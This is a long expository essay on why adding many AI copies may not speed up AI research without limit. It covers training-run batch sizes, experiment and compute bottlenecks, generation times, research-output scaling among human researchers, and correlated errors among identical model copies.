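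The ceiling rises steeply as AI takes over tasks that people do now. With infinitely productive machines, the ceiling is 4 if AI takes over a quarter of those tasks and 225 if it takes over 90%. Jones supports this form of the law with a 2019 study of hundreds of scientific fields. The median field fitted the law well, but the study compared different mixes of people, not machines. Jones also points out that a computer does in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists do not understand the economy thousands of times faster than before.

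### Why more chips do not shorten a training run without limit

Training updates a model's weights one batch of text at a time, and each update has to start from the weights that the previous one produced. An operator with more chips can use larger batches, so the run needs fewer updates, or split each update over more chips, so each one finishes sooner.

Larger batches help because each batch gives only a noisy estimate of how the weights should change. More text reduces the noise, but beyond a certain size, the critical batch size, the estimate is already good enough that doubling the batch saves few updates. A standard approximation is:

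updates needed = minimum updates × (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

Suppose a training run needs at least 500,000 updates of five seconds each, so no batch size can get it below 29 days. At the critical batch size, it needs a million updates and lasts 58 days. With ten times as many chips and a batch ten times as large, it needs 550,000 updates and lasts 32 days, but uses 5.5 times as much total computation. The critical batch size tends to grow as training proceeds, so large runs can make use of larger batches than small ones.

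Splitting each update across more chips also saves only a limited amount of time. The calculation has to pass forward through every layer and then back, and the chips have to combine their weight changes before the next update starts. Communication delays between chips eventually outweigh the time saved on arithmetic, as they do when a copy writes tokens.

Developers also choose to make runs long, because a longer run gets more training out of the same chips. Speakers on Epoch AI's podcast *AI in 2040* call three to six months reasonable and say that returns fall beyond that. One recalls that the longest runs had been getting about 30% longer each year for some five years. A laboratory with a million copies waiting for results could choose shorter runs, but its models would get less training unless it also had more chips.

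### Experiments in sequence and physical work

Some experiments have to wait for others because their results decide what to try next. Five six-day experiments in a row take 30 days. If each has three possible results, and researchers can work out in advance which experiment should follow each result, they could run every branch at once and finish in six days, but they would need 121 experiments instead of five. In practice, a surprising result often suggests an experiment that nobody had planned.

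Physical work is slower still. One AI researcher told Forethought that a shortage of real-world data severely limits robotics, and that AI for protein folding or for controlling fusion reactors also needs real-world data to confirm that it works. The researcher thought the best use of abundant thinking might be to design laboratories that return results faster. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) adds that greater intelligence does not speed up clinical trials, shipping hardware or regulatory approval. This limit affects AI research less than medicine, because much AI research needs only computers. But AI research also depends on chip factories, which take years to build.

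### Human review

People who direct and check the copies can also hold them up. Liang models this with a version of Amdahl's law in which human judgement is the slow step. A task consists of E decisions, and a fraction ν of them are novel, meaning that the agent cannot predict what the person wants. The person has to specify those, check the output, correct mistakes and divide up the work:

human effort = (ν + checking + correcting + dividing) × E

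The last three terms measure the human effort each decision takes. If one decision in ten is novel, agents can't speed up novel decisions, and all decisions take equally long, then even infinitely fast agents make the work at most ten times as fast. Better agents reduce the human effort per decision, but a task twice as long still takes twice the effort. Human effort stops growing with the length of the task only when agents need no help.

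Small error rates also call for frequent checks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time. For an 80% chance that a stretch of work contains no mistakes, a person has to check every 22 steps. At 99.9% per step, a person has to check every 223 steps, so a project of 10,000 steps needs about 45 checks instead of about 450. By the formula in Liang's paper, each tenfold cut in the error rate makes the checks about ten times rarer, although Liang describes this kind of improvement as only logarithmic.

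The simulations in *The Novelty Bottleneck* use the same assumptions as the formula, so they illustrate the argument but don't test it. The central assumption is that novel decisions need a person. A system that could do a researcher's whole job could make most of those decisions itself, but Liang excludes that case from the model. Liang thinks agents that learn during a task are the most likely to prove the model wrong.

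Human review would slow the work only where a company or a government required it, though there are good reasons to require it. If a million copies each wrote a one-page report every day and a person could read 200 pages a day, reading everything would take 5,000 people. A laboratory could have other copies read the reports and pass on the important ones, but it would then depend on the copies' judgment of each other's work.

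### Five researchers on a 900-fold workforce

Forethought asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies how much faster AI would progress if there were 30 copies per employee, each working at 30 times human speed, for 900 times the present labour. In this scenario, the copies had their own chips, while computing power for experiments kept growing at its usual rate. Forethought conducted the interviews in March 2024 and published them a year later.

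Most of the researchers said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already queuing for chips, so extra labour would not bring an enormous speed-up. The table gives their estimates as multiples of the current pace. The last two columns cover only the experimental part of a project.

| Researcher | One past project | Overall AI progress | If no experiment had bugs | If experiments were as small as possible |
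|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 to 3 | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 3.3 | 1.5 to 2 | More than from fixing bugs |
| 3 | 8 to 11, perhaps far more | 20 | 2 to 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5 to 10 | 2 to 5 | A massive speed-up |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 to 10 | 1.05 | 1.15 to 1.2 |

If we take the middle of each range, the geometric mean is about 5 for overall progress and also about 5 for the single project, among the four who gave a figure. We use the geometric mean because it suits multiples better than an ordinary average. A fivefold gain is very little for 900 times the labour, but it is three times what the ten-day cycle allows. At 30 times human speed, it requires either that thinking and coding take about 83% of the time today, or that the copies also find ways to spend less time on experiments. Researcher 3 clearly expected the second.

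The researchers also disagreed about how the speed-up would change over time. Researcher 4 expected three years' worth of progress to come ten times faster, but ten years' worth only about three times faster. Researchers 1 and 5 expected the longer stretch to speed up more.

Five people are too few for the average to mean much, especially when their estimates range from 1.5 to 20. Forethought found them through its professional contacts and considers them most representative of researchers who expect fast progress. They also answered in early 2024, before they could have had any experience with agents doing research.

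### Chips for experiments

A shortage of chips limits research even when each experiment is quick. A laboratory that can run 100 six-day experiments at a time completes about 6,100 a year, however many researchers it has. If a million copies shared that capacity equally, each could run one experiment every 164 years.

Economists describe how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and more labour can make up for a lack of computing power. If it is below 1, they are complements, and extra labour eventually stops helping. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works out what this would mean for AI research. If both inputs count equally and computing power stays fixed, unlimited labour can speed up progress by at most:

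ceiling = 2^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

A 2014 study of American factories estimated σ between labour and machinery at 0.7, which gives a ceiling of about 5, but nobody knows whether factories are a good guide to AI research. Published estimates for the wider economy give ceilings from about 2 to 100.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates σ for AI research itself, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. It examines how the companies changed their mix of researchers and chips as the relative price of the two changed. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. Companies do this when inputs are substitutes, and the estimate of σ was about 2.6.

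A second version of the model measures computing power by how many experiments it could run at close to the size of the largest AI models. These experiments became more expensive as AI models grew, yet companies spent a larger share of their money on them, as we would expect if the experiments were essential. In this version, the estimate of σ was about zero, meaning that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

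The analysis favours the second version, but only weakly, because much of the data is guesswork. For example, it assumes that research used the same multiple of training compute at every company in every year. This nearly fixes the number of large experiments a company could run, so the assumption may have produced much of the second result. Which version is right depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models.

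### Getting more out of each experiment

Forethought argues that the factory figures overstate the limit. Better researchers can get the same answer from a smaller or shorter experiment, whereas a factory with twice as many workers cannot make do with half a machine. More efficient algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need. If a discovery halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments with such models.

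Stopping failing runs early could speed up research further. Suppose that two thirds of all six-day runs fail, and that copies watching around the clock can tell after one day which ones will. The average run then takes 2.7 days, so the same chips can run 2.25 times as many. With thinking 30 times faster, the ten-day cycle takes 2.8 days, and research goes 3.6 times as fast, compared with 1.63 times without early stopping. These numbers are invented. In practice, a run that looks bad after a day sometimes recovers.

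Fixing bugs before running an experiment would also help, particularly if bugs include experiments that answer the wrong question. Several researchers Forethought interviewed thought the gain would be largest for small experiments, where writing the code takes most of the time. Large runs lose little to bugs because researchers already test the code at small scale.

They disagreed more about choosing experiments. One thought that competent researchers already choose nearly as well as anyone could, since the results are noisy and past experiments are a limited guide. Another thought that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so choosing slightly better would help enormously. Copies that had read the entire research literature might be able to do that.

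Some methods work only at scale, which weakens the most important objection here, that copies could run small experiments and extrapolate to large models. One interviewee suggested that training on human feedback, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4, might not have improved GPT-2 at all. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a University of Chicago team's review, which found that the largest past algorithmic advances needed a lot of computing power to develop and validate.

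Forethought replies that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The number of experiments near that size has therefore fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithms have kept improving. Both findings can be true because experiments shrank relative to the largest models but still grew in absolute size, as laboratories had more chips every year. A workforce that suddenly multiplied on a fixed stock of chips would not have that growth, except where better algorithms made up for it.

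Some improvements need few large experiments. Copies could write better instructions and software tools for existing models, fine-tune many specialised versions, or produce better training data. Forethought thinks research would shift towards whichever of these routes was open, and that a ceiling below 10 is implausible. Its own interviews suggest a lower ceiling. In the model behind the ceiling formula, a fivefold gain from 900 times the labour corresponds to a σ of about 0.72 and a ceiling of about 6. The two ceilings are not quite comparable, since the copies in the interviews were only as able as the staff they replaced, while Forethought's ceiling allows for researchers of unlimited ability. But for copies of today's researchers, a ceiling below 10 seems quite possible.

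### Generation time

A better training method improves the copies only after the developer has used it to train and test a new model. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the time needed for one cycle of research, training and testing the "generation time". If a generation takes twelve months, including five for training and testing, even infinitely fast research can only shorten it to five months.

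AI capability improves in steps. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only a limited number of generations fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite, no matter how large the steps are. Many models of accelerating progress instead treat improvement as continuous, which can remove this limit. For example, if capability grows continuously at a rate proportional to its own square, it reaches infinity on a definite date.

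Growth without limit by a fixed date therefore requires generation times that shrink fast enough for their total to be finite. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, which doubles their own speed, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings in four years. If the generations instead took one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the total time would grow without limit, and there would be no fixed date by which growth became infinite.

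Few people expect capability to become infinite, so the practical question is how short a generation of AI systems can get. Copies can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but that changes only a small part of what makes the system good at research. A better method for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, takes months to develop and use. A successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. According to the paper, growth would probably accelerate while generation times fell, then continue at a fast but steady rate.

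Progress can still be very rapid with a minimum generation time. If a generation took a month and doubled capability, capability would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Even if the gains per generation were no larger than today's, running the whole research process ten times faster would fit a decade of progress into each year. Forethought suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

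## How research output grows with headcount among humans

When two laboratories find the same thing in the same month, science gains only one finding, an effect economists call "stepping on toes". This duplication is one reason why ten times as many researchers may make fewer than ten times as many discoveries, even if nobody has to wait for chips or experiments. Evidence on the size of this loss comes from human research, where duplication is hard to separate from competition for jobs, time spent in meetings and other problems that AI copies might avoid.

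### The parallelization exponent

The standard formula goes back to Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. (He is not the Ben Jones who described the burden of knowledge.)

new ideas per year = constant × researchers^λ × existing ideas^φ

The parallelization exponent, λ, determines how much adding researchers increases research output. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many new ideas. At λ = 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers count as only ten times the effort, because the square root of 100 is 10. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) suggests that λ is below 1 because some added researchers would duplicate other people's work.

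λ also compares the newest researcher with the average one. At λ = 0.5, one more researcher adds half as much as the average researcher contributes. The exponent applies to the number of researchers and not to their speed, since a faster researcher does not duplicate anyone's work.

### Ideas getting harder to find

The other exponent, φ, measures the net effect of past discoveries on present research. Past discoveries can make research easier by providing better tools and theories. They can also make it harder. Jones compares this to fishing in a pond where each catch leaves fewer fish.

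People often confuse a low λ with ideas getting harder to find. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculate that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Today's researchers face a harder problem, so this figure doesn't show that extra researchers achieve little. λ depends on how much faster chips would have improved if the industry had employed 18 times as many people in the 1970s.

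If λ is low, a laboratory gets less from a thousand copies working for one year than from one copy working for a thousand years. But if ideas get harder to find, each advance takes more work than the last, whether many copies work in parallel or one works alone.

Historical data rarely separate the two effects. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses a version of the formula in which an exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When research effort and technology both grow steadily, the ratio of their growth rates gives only λ ÷ β. Suppose chip density doubled every two years for 45 years while the number of researchers grew 18-fold. Density would have doubled about 22 times and the number of researchers about four times, a ratio of a little over 5. These figures fit λ = 1 with β = 0.19 and λ = 0.5 with β = 0.09 equally well.

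### Estimates from countries and industries

Economists have nevertheless estimated λ many times, often from how patents or productivity vary with research effort. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined the published estimates in a meta-regression, a statistical analysis of other studies' results, and found an average of about 0.2. At that value, doubling research effort produces only 15% more new ideas, and a hundredfold increase produces 2.5 times as many. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists individual estimates from 0.10 to 0.85, and the range from 0.20 to 0.85 comes from a single paper on OECD countries.

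The average of 0.2 is probably too low for a question about headcount. Sequeira and Neves found higher values in studies that measured research by labour and in studies that used instrumental variables, a technique that relies only on changes in research effort that have an outside cause. Patents are also a poor measure of ideas. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, doubt an earlier estimate of 0.2 partly because the number of patents showed no clear trend for most of the twentieth century.

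Jones and Williams get a higher figure from the returns on research spending:

1. American industry spent about 2.2% of output on research, and productivity grew by 1.25% a year.
2. If research produced all of that growth, the average dollar of research raised yearly output by 57 cents.
3. Studies of industries suggest that one extra dollar raised it by at least 30 cents.
4. Dividing the extra dollar's effect by the average dollar's gives a λ of about 0.5.

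They consider this a plausible lower bound, but are not confident enough in it to fix λ in their own model, which covers values from 0 to 1. In a typical run, the economy spends about the right amount on research if λ is 0.25, but if λ is 1, it should spend 2.6 times as much as it does.

Spending data also combine the effects of duplicated work and of difficulty recruiting. A field that expands quickly has to pay higher wages and may have to accept less able people, so each extra dollar buys less research even if no two people do the same work. Erdil and colleagues warn that adjusting for wages may not fully correct for this. The recruitment problem would not affect AI copies, since they are all equally able.

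The measurements are so weak that Erdil and colleagues often could not rule out λ = 0, which would implausibly mean that research effort makes no difference. One difficulty is deciding whom to count. For computer chess, one could count only the people working on the leading programs or everyone in the world working on game-playing software. In a new field, the first group can grow much faster than the second, so the choice affects the estimate.

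### Laboratory size

Data on individual laboratories are more precise. Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, emailed 2,849 British biologists about the size of their groups, got usable answers from 398 group leaders, and counted each group's papers over five years. The groups had 1 to 31 members, with an average of 7.3. The number of papers grew with group size to the power 0.57, so a group twice as large published about 48% more.

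This exponent looks like λ, but it seems to have a different cause. When Cook and colleagues fitted the number of papers directly, a straight line described the data well:

papers in five years = 10.1 + 1.9 × members other than the leader

A curve did not fit the data significantly better than a straight line, so each new member added about the same number of papers in a large group as in a small one. Output per person fell mainly because the leader seems to contribute far more than anyone else, and a larger group still has only one leader. Among the other members, those with more experience also added more, about 3.5 papers in five years for a postdoctoral researcher and about 1.5 for a PhD student. An AI laboratory could fill every position with a copy of its best researcher, which would remove this cause of diminishing returns.

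Counting papers hides duplication, because two groups that publish the same result get credit for two papers. Average citations per paper, a rough measure of importance, hardly rose with group size.

Other studies of scale in biomedical research have mixed results on whether returns diminish. The review *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* covers 42 papers that each had a single overall conclusion. Fifteen found increasing returns, 9 found diminishing returns, 7 found constant returns, 3 found that a middling size was best, and 8 had no clear result. Studies of this kind can also miss most of the stepping-on-toes effect. One team or university can double in size without running short of questions to study because it is a small part of its field, whereas a million AI researchers would be a large field by themselves.

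### Large teams and large fields

Team size may also affect what kind of work people do. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. It counted a work as disruptive if later works cited it without also citing the earlier work it drew on, a sign that it had replaced that work. Small teams' work was more disruptive, while large teams more often developed existing ideas. Most of the difference appeared when the same people moved between small and large teams, so it can't be explained only by who joins each kind of team.

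It is unclear whether large groups of AI copies would also favor safe projects. Large human teams may do so to satisfy funders and protect their careers, and copies have no careers. But a large group may also find it easier to agree on a familiar idea than on a strange one, which could happen among copies too. A laboratory could avoid this by dividing its copies into small teams.

In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) analyzed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In years when a field published more papers, a larger share of citations went to already famous papers. The list of leading papers changed more slowly, and new papers were less likely to join it. Chu and Evans suggest that researchers who face too many new papers fall back on well-known work.

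AI copies read much faster than people, so reading time should limit them less, although a million copies would write far more papers. Citations are also an imperfect measure of progress. A field's most-cited papers may stay the same because researchers overlook new ideas, or because the old ideas are right.

### Sudden arrivals of researchers

The best test of λ would be a sudden jump in the number of researchers, with output measured before ideas had time to get harder to find. Migration sometimes comes close. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, studied the arrival of Soviet mathematicians in the United States after 1992. American mathematicians whose specialities overlapped with those of the Soviets became less productive and more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or stop publishing. The newcomers' work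 made up for the loss, but there was no evidence that it greatly increased total output.

Taken at face value, this implies a λ near zero. But universities had a limited number of posts, so newcomers who got them left fewer for Americans. Copies do not need professorships or a publication record, so this kind of competition would not reduce their output, though competition for chips might.

German Jewish chemists who fled to the United States after 1933 had a more positive effect on American invention. In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014) found that patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields compared with the fields of other German chemists. The increase came from new researchers entering those fields, not from established inventors becoming more productive.

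Neither episode is a clean test of λ, because the newcomers brought knowledge as well as labour. Soviet mathematics had developed in partial isolation for decades, and the German chemists knew things that American chemists did not. Another copy of a model adds only labour, so in this respect the evidence from human migration probably overstates how useful extra copies would be.

### Simultaneous discovery

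Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that such cases are normal in science, and that discoveries only one person would have made are the exception. Clancy objects in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists of famous coincidences show only that independent discovery is possible. Measuring how often it happens would require a survey of all ideas, including those that only one person had.

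Jones and Williams distinguish accidental duplication from deliberate races, in which rivals pursue the same invention because the first to finish gets the patent. AI copies in one laboratory would have no reason to race each other for credit, but competing laboratories would still have a reason to race, and accidental duplication would remain a problem.

To see how research output grows with headcount, suppose a field has 1,000 equally promising questions. Each takes one researcher a year to answer, and each researcher independently picks one at random.

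| Researchers | Different questions answered | λ for the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | |
| 1,000 | 632 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

If the researchers shared a list of who was working on what, the first 1,000 could answer every question, leaving the other 99,000 with nothing to do. AI copies could keep such a list more easily than people can, since they can check it before each task and do not need to hide their plans from colleagues. But many questions make sense only after someone has answered earlier ones, and this would limit copies as much as people. So λ falls as the workforce grows, as Trammell suspects it would in real research.

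Identical copies would also not choose at random, and if they all judged the same hundred questions to be the most promising, they would overlap more than in the table. The economist Daron Acemoglu argues that markets already make research too uniform, and that researchers with different interests and ideas partly correct this by choosing less profitable projects. Copies of one model might lack that variety unless someone assigned them different projects.

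Some duplication is useful, because a second laboratory that independently reaches the same result gives people more reason to believe it. But a confirmation is rarely worth as much as a new discovery, and the tenth confirmation adds very little.

### Brooks's law

Extra people can also slow down the ones already working. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an operating system at IBM, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. New staff need training from people who would otherwise be working, and a larger team has more pairs of people who may need to talk. With n people, the number of pairs is:

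channels = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

Ten people have 45 channels, a hundred have 4,950, and a million have about 500 billion. If each person spends a share c of their time on each colleague, the team's useful work is:

output = n × (1 − c × (n − 1))

At c = 1%, output is highest with about 50 people, who do the work of 25. With 101 people, communication takes up all their time.

Copies would probably lose less time to communication, because new copies need almost no training and can exchange notes in seconds. If this cut c to 0.01%, the best team size would rise to about 5,000, a large increase but still far less than a million. A larger workforce would have to divide its work so that most copies never needed to talk to each other, as large human organisations do.

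### A thousandfold increase

The number of researchers has never suddenly grown a thousandfold, so no study measures λ for such an increase. The 18-fold growth in chip research took decades, and the groups of migrants were small compared with the fields they joined. Applying a measured λ to a thousandfold increase assumes that λ stays constant, but in the example with 1,000 questions it fell from 0.82 to zero. Human data also include the effects of jobs, wages and leadership, which would be different for copies.

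Forecasters therefore choose λ largely by judgement, typically between about 0.4 and 0.6. Davidson and Houlden (2025) use 0.6 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* and say they know of no good evidence for the value. Their model multiplies λ by the share of progress that comes from researchers rather than computing power, which they put at 0.5. They let the product vary from half to twice its central value. If the share stays at 0.5, this range corresponds to a λ between 0.3 and 1.2. A λ above 1 would mean that extra researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way.

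The choice of λ makes a large difference at this scale. A thousand times as many researchers count as 16 times the effort at λ = 0.4, 63 times at λ = 0.6, and only 4 times at the meta-regression's average of 0.2. A single exponent from human data may well be too low for the first few thousand copies, which would avoid many of the problems of human groups, and too high for the last few hundred thousand, which might have no useful questions left to work on.

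## Identical copies and correlated errors

Copies of a model with the same weights tend to miss the same mistakes. If a hundred copies check a calculation and all of them approve it, the last 99 approvals may add very little evidence that it is correct. How much they add depends on the error correlation, ρ, which is 0 if one copy's mistakes are unrelated to another's and 1 if all copies always make the same mistakes.

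### Effective team size

Suppose N copies estimate the same number and somebody averages their answers. Statisticians measure the uncertainty of an estimate by its variance, and V is the variance of one copy's estimate. To get the variance of the average, we add V once for each copy and ρ × V once for each of the N × (N − 1) ordered pairs of copies, then divide by N²:

variance of the average = V × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ) ÷ N

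For independent copies, this would be V ÷ N. The effective team size is the number of independent copies whose average would be just as uncertain:

effective team size = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

A thousand copies with ρ = 0.1 have an effective team size of 1,000 ÷ 100.9, or about ten.

| Copies | ρ = 0.001 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 91 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
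| 1,000 | 500 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 999 | 100 | 10 | 2.0 |

However many copies there are, the effective team size cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ. For a million copies to be worth 10,000 independent ones, ρ would have to be about 0.0001. The formula applies only when all the copies answer the same question and somebody combines their answers.

### Majority votes

The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if independent voters are each right more than half the time, a majority vote gets closer to certainty as the group grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, adapt this to correlated voters by using the effective team size instead of the number of voters:

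chance that the majority is right ≈ Φ((p − 0.5) ÷ √(p × (1 − p) ÷ effective team size))

Here p is each voter's chance of being right, and Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given value. At p = 60%, a majority vote of 101 independent copies is right about 98% of the time. If the copies' errors are correlated at ρ = 0.1, this falls to about 73%, and even a million copies reach only about 74%.

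This is only an approximation, because the same ρ can arise in different ways. Suppose that on one question in ten, all copies give the same answer, which is right 60% of the time. On the other questions, each copy is independently right 60% of the time. The correlation is again 0.1, but a vote of a million copies would be right 96% of the time. Voting works much better when copies answer identically on a few questions than when they share a moderate bias on every question.

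### The Ringelmann study

In 1913, Maximilien Ringelmann reported that people pulling a rope together each pull less hard than they do alone. Bertalanič and Fortuna looked for a similar loss in teams of up to 30 language models. Their main model was Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7 billion weights. Each copy answered a question alone, then revised its answer twice after seeing either the other copies' answers (the debate condition), only its own previous answer, or answers to unrelated questions.

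They measured the variety of the final answers as an equivalent number of equally common answers. A team of 30 copies scores 1 if they all agree and 30 if every copy gives a different answer. The table gives the results for teams of 30. The last column is for debating teams that mixed three families of models, with 200 questions per test.

| Test | Debate | Own answer only | Unrelated answers | Debate, mixed families |
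|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard (multiple choice) | 1.12 | 1.21 | 1.37 | 1.34 |
| GPQA (multiple choice) | 1.15 | 1.29 | 1.76 | 1.27 |
| GSM-Hard (free-form mathematics) | 1.79 | 6.10 | 6.44 | 2.25 |

To describe how this changes with team size, Bertalanič and Fortuna let the correlation fall as the team grows:

ρ = ρ₁ × N^(−δ)

ρ₁ and δ appear in the paper as c and β. If δ is 0, the correlation stays the same as the team grows, and the effective team size levels off at 1 ÷ ρ₁. In debate, δ was close to 0 on all three tests, and the effective size levelled off at 1.2 to 1.8. On free-form mathematics without debate, δ was about 0.25, so the effective size kept growing slowly. At that rate, a thousand copies would have an effective size of 16 or 17, and a million would have one below 100, but nobody tested teams of more than 30.

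On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Hard, the copies agreed almost completely before they had seen each other's answers, so debate was not the main cause of their sameness. On free-form mathematics, debate did reduce variety, but this made little difference to accuracy. Most of the six different answers were wrong, and the teams that kept them got 28% of the questions right, compared with 26% for the debating teams. When Bertalanič and Fortuna counted only whether each copy was right or wrong, the effective size on this test levelled off between 1.1 and 1.4 under all three conditions. Part of the correlation between copies comes from the questions, since copies tend to succeed together on easy ones and fail together on hard ones.

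The unanimous answers are more worrying for anyone who relies on agreement. After debate, all 30 copies gave the same answer to 76% of the GPQA questions, and that answer was wrong in nearly two thirds of those cases.

In the paper's figures, mixing model families raised the ceiling on effective team size to between 1.8 and 2.9 but did not remove it, although according to the paper's abstract only mixing escapes the ceiling. Showing copies unrelated answers produced more variety than mixing families and letting them debate. Larger models agreed even more, with ceilings of about 1.0 to 1.3 for a 32-billion-weight version of Qwen. But this measure counts agreement on right answers as a loss, so a more accurate model will tend to score lower.

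The formula closely fitted all 44 combinations of model, test and condition. For the main model, results from teams of two, three and five also predicted those from larger teams with an average error of 5.5%, which is stronger evidence than the fit. A laboratory could therefore run a small trial before paying for a large team. However, the study is a preprint, and most of its models are far smaller than those an AI company would use for research. Its questions had fixed answers, and the copies had no tools and all did the same job.

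### Shared mistakes

Different models also make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Pairs from a set of 71 models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

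Random picking is a low baseline for agreement between models, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as to models. When two strong models agree with each other and disagree with the answer key, it may also be that the key is wrong.

Kim and colleagues then had some of the models grade the others' answers. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake, so the judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company or family. The problem would be most severe if copies reviewed each other's research.

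Voting among models does not necessarily improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Models that failed on a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The paper reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and concludes that the group "knows" the answer. This is weak evidence, because if each question had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

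### The same research ideas

Copies can also keep producing the same ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each model it tested to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto. It converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scored the lists' similarity, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, whereas answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82.

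Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request get high similarity scores even when their ideas differ, because they share a topic and a format. They found that pairs with different ideas had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs of answers to the same request passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained. Schaeffer and colleagues also had a model label what each metaphor compared time to, and 80.5% of the answers included a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how varied human answers would be.

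The best-known count of repeated research ideas is from *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). A model generated 4,000 ideas on each of several topics, and only about 200 per topic were not near-duplicates of earlier ones. New ideas became rarer with each batch until the number of distinct ideas levelled off. The count also used a similarity threshold of 0.8 but compared texts with a different program, so it may have treated some different ideas as duplicates.

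*ResearchGym* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the methods themselves. It gave agents real AI research tasks, including one on training a model on new tasks without losing old skills. In more than 20 attempts at that task, every agent combined a small LoRA add-on with a penalty for changing important weights, though the agents gave their methods different names. The instructions strongly encouraged them to propose many ideas or search the literature, but they rarely did.

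Models also propose certain kinds of research more often than people do. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) took 11,683 published papers and found four to eight earlier papers that each one built on. They then gave nine models the same earlier work and asked for a new idea based on it. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas proposed connecting separate lines of research, compared with 12% of the human papers. But the instructions told the models to look for gaps across the papers they were given, which may have encouraged such proposals.

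Other results suggest a smaller difference. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) finds that AI ideas within a research area covered a range only 7.5% narrower than human papers. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes agents carrying out whole empirical studies as "methodologically diverse". How much copies repeat each other therefore seems to depend heavily on the task and the measure.

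### Diversity and ability

In *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page made a well-known general argument for variety. In their model, each solver has a fixed set of rules for improving the current solution. When one solver gets stuck, another continues from the same point, and the group stops when no member can improve the solution. Hong and Page proved that, under certain conditions, a random group does better than a group of the best individual solvers.

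The proof compares a varied group with a group of clones. If the pool of candidates is large enough, it contains many copies of the best solver, so a group of the best solvers consists entirely of these copies. They all get stuck in the same places, so the group does no better than one of them. A large enough random group contains every kind of solver. The theorem assumes that, for any imperfect solution, some kind of solver can improve it, so the random group always reaches the best solution.

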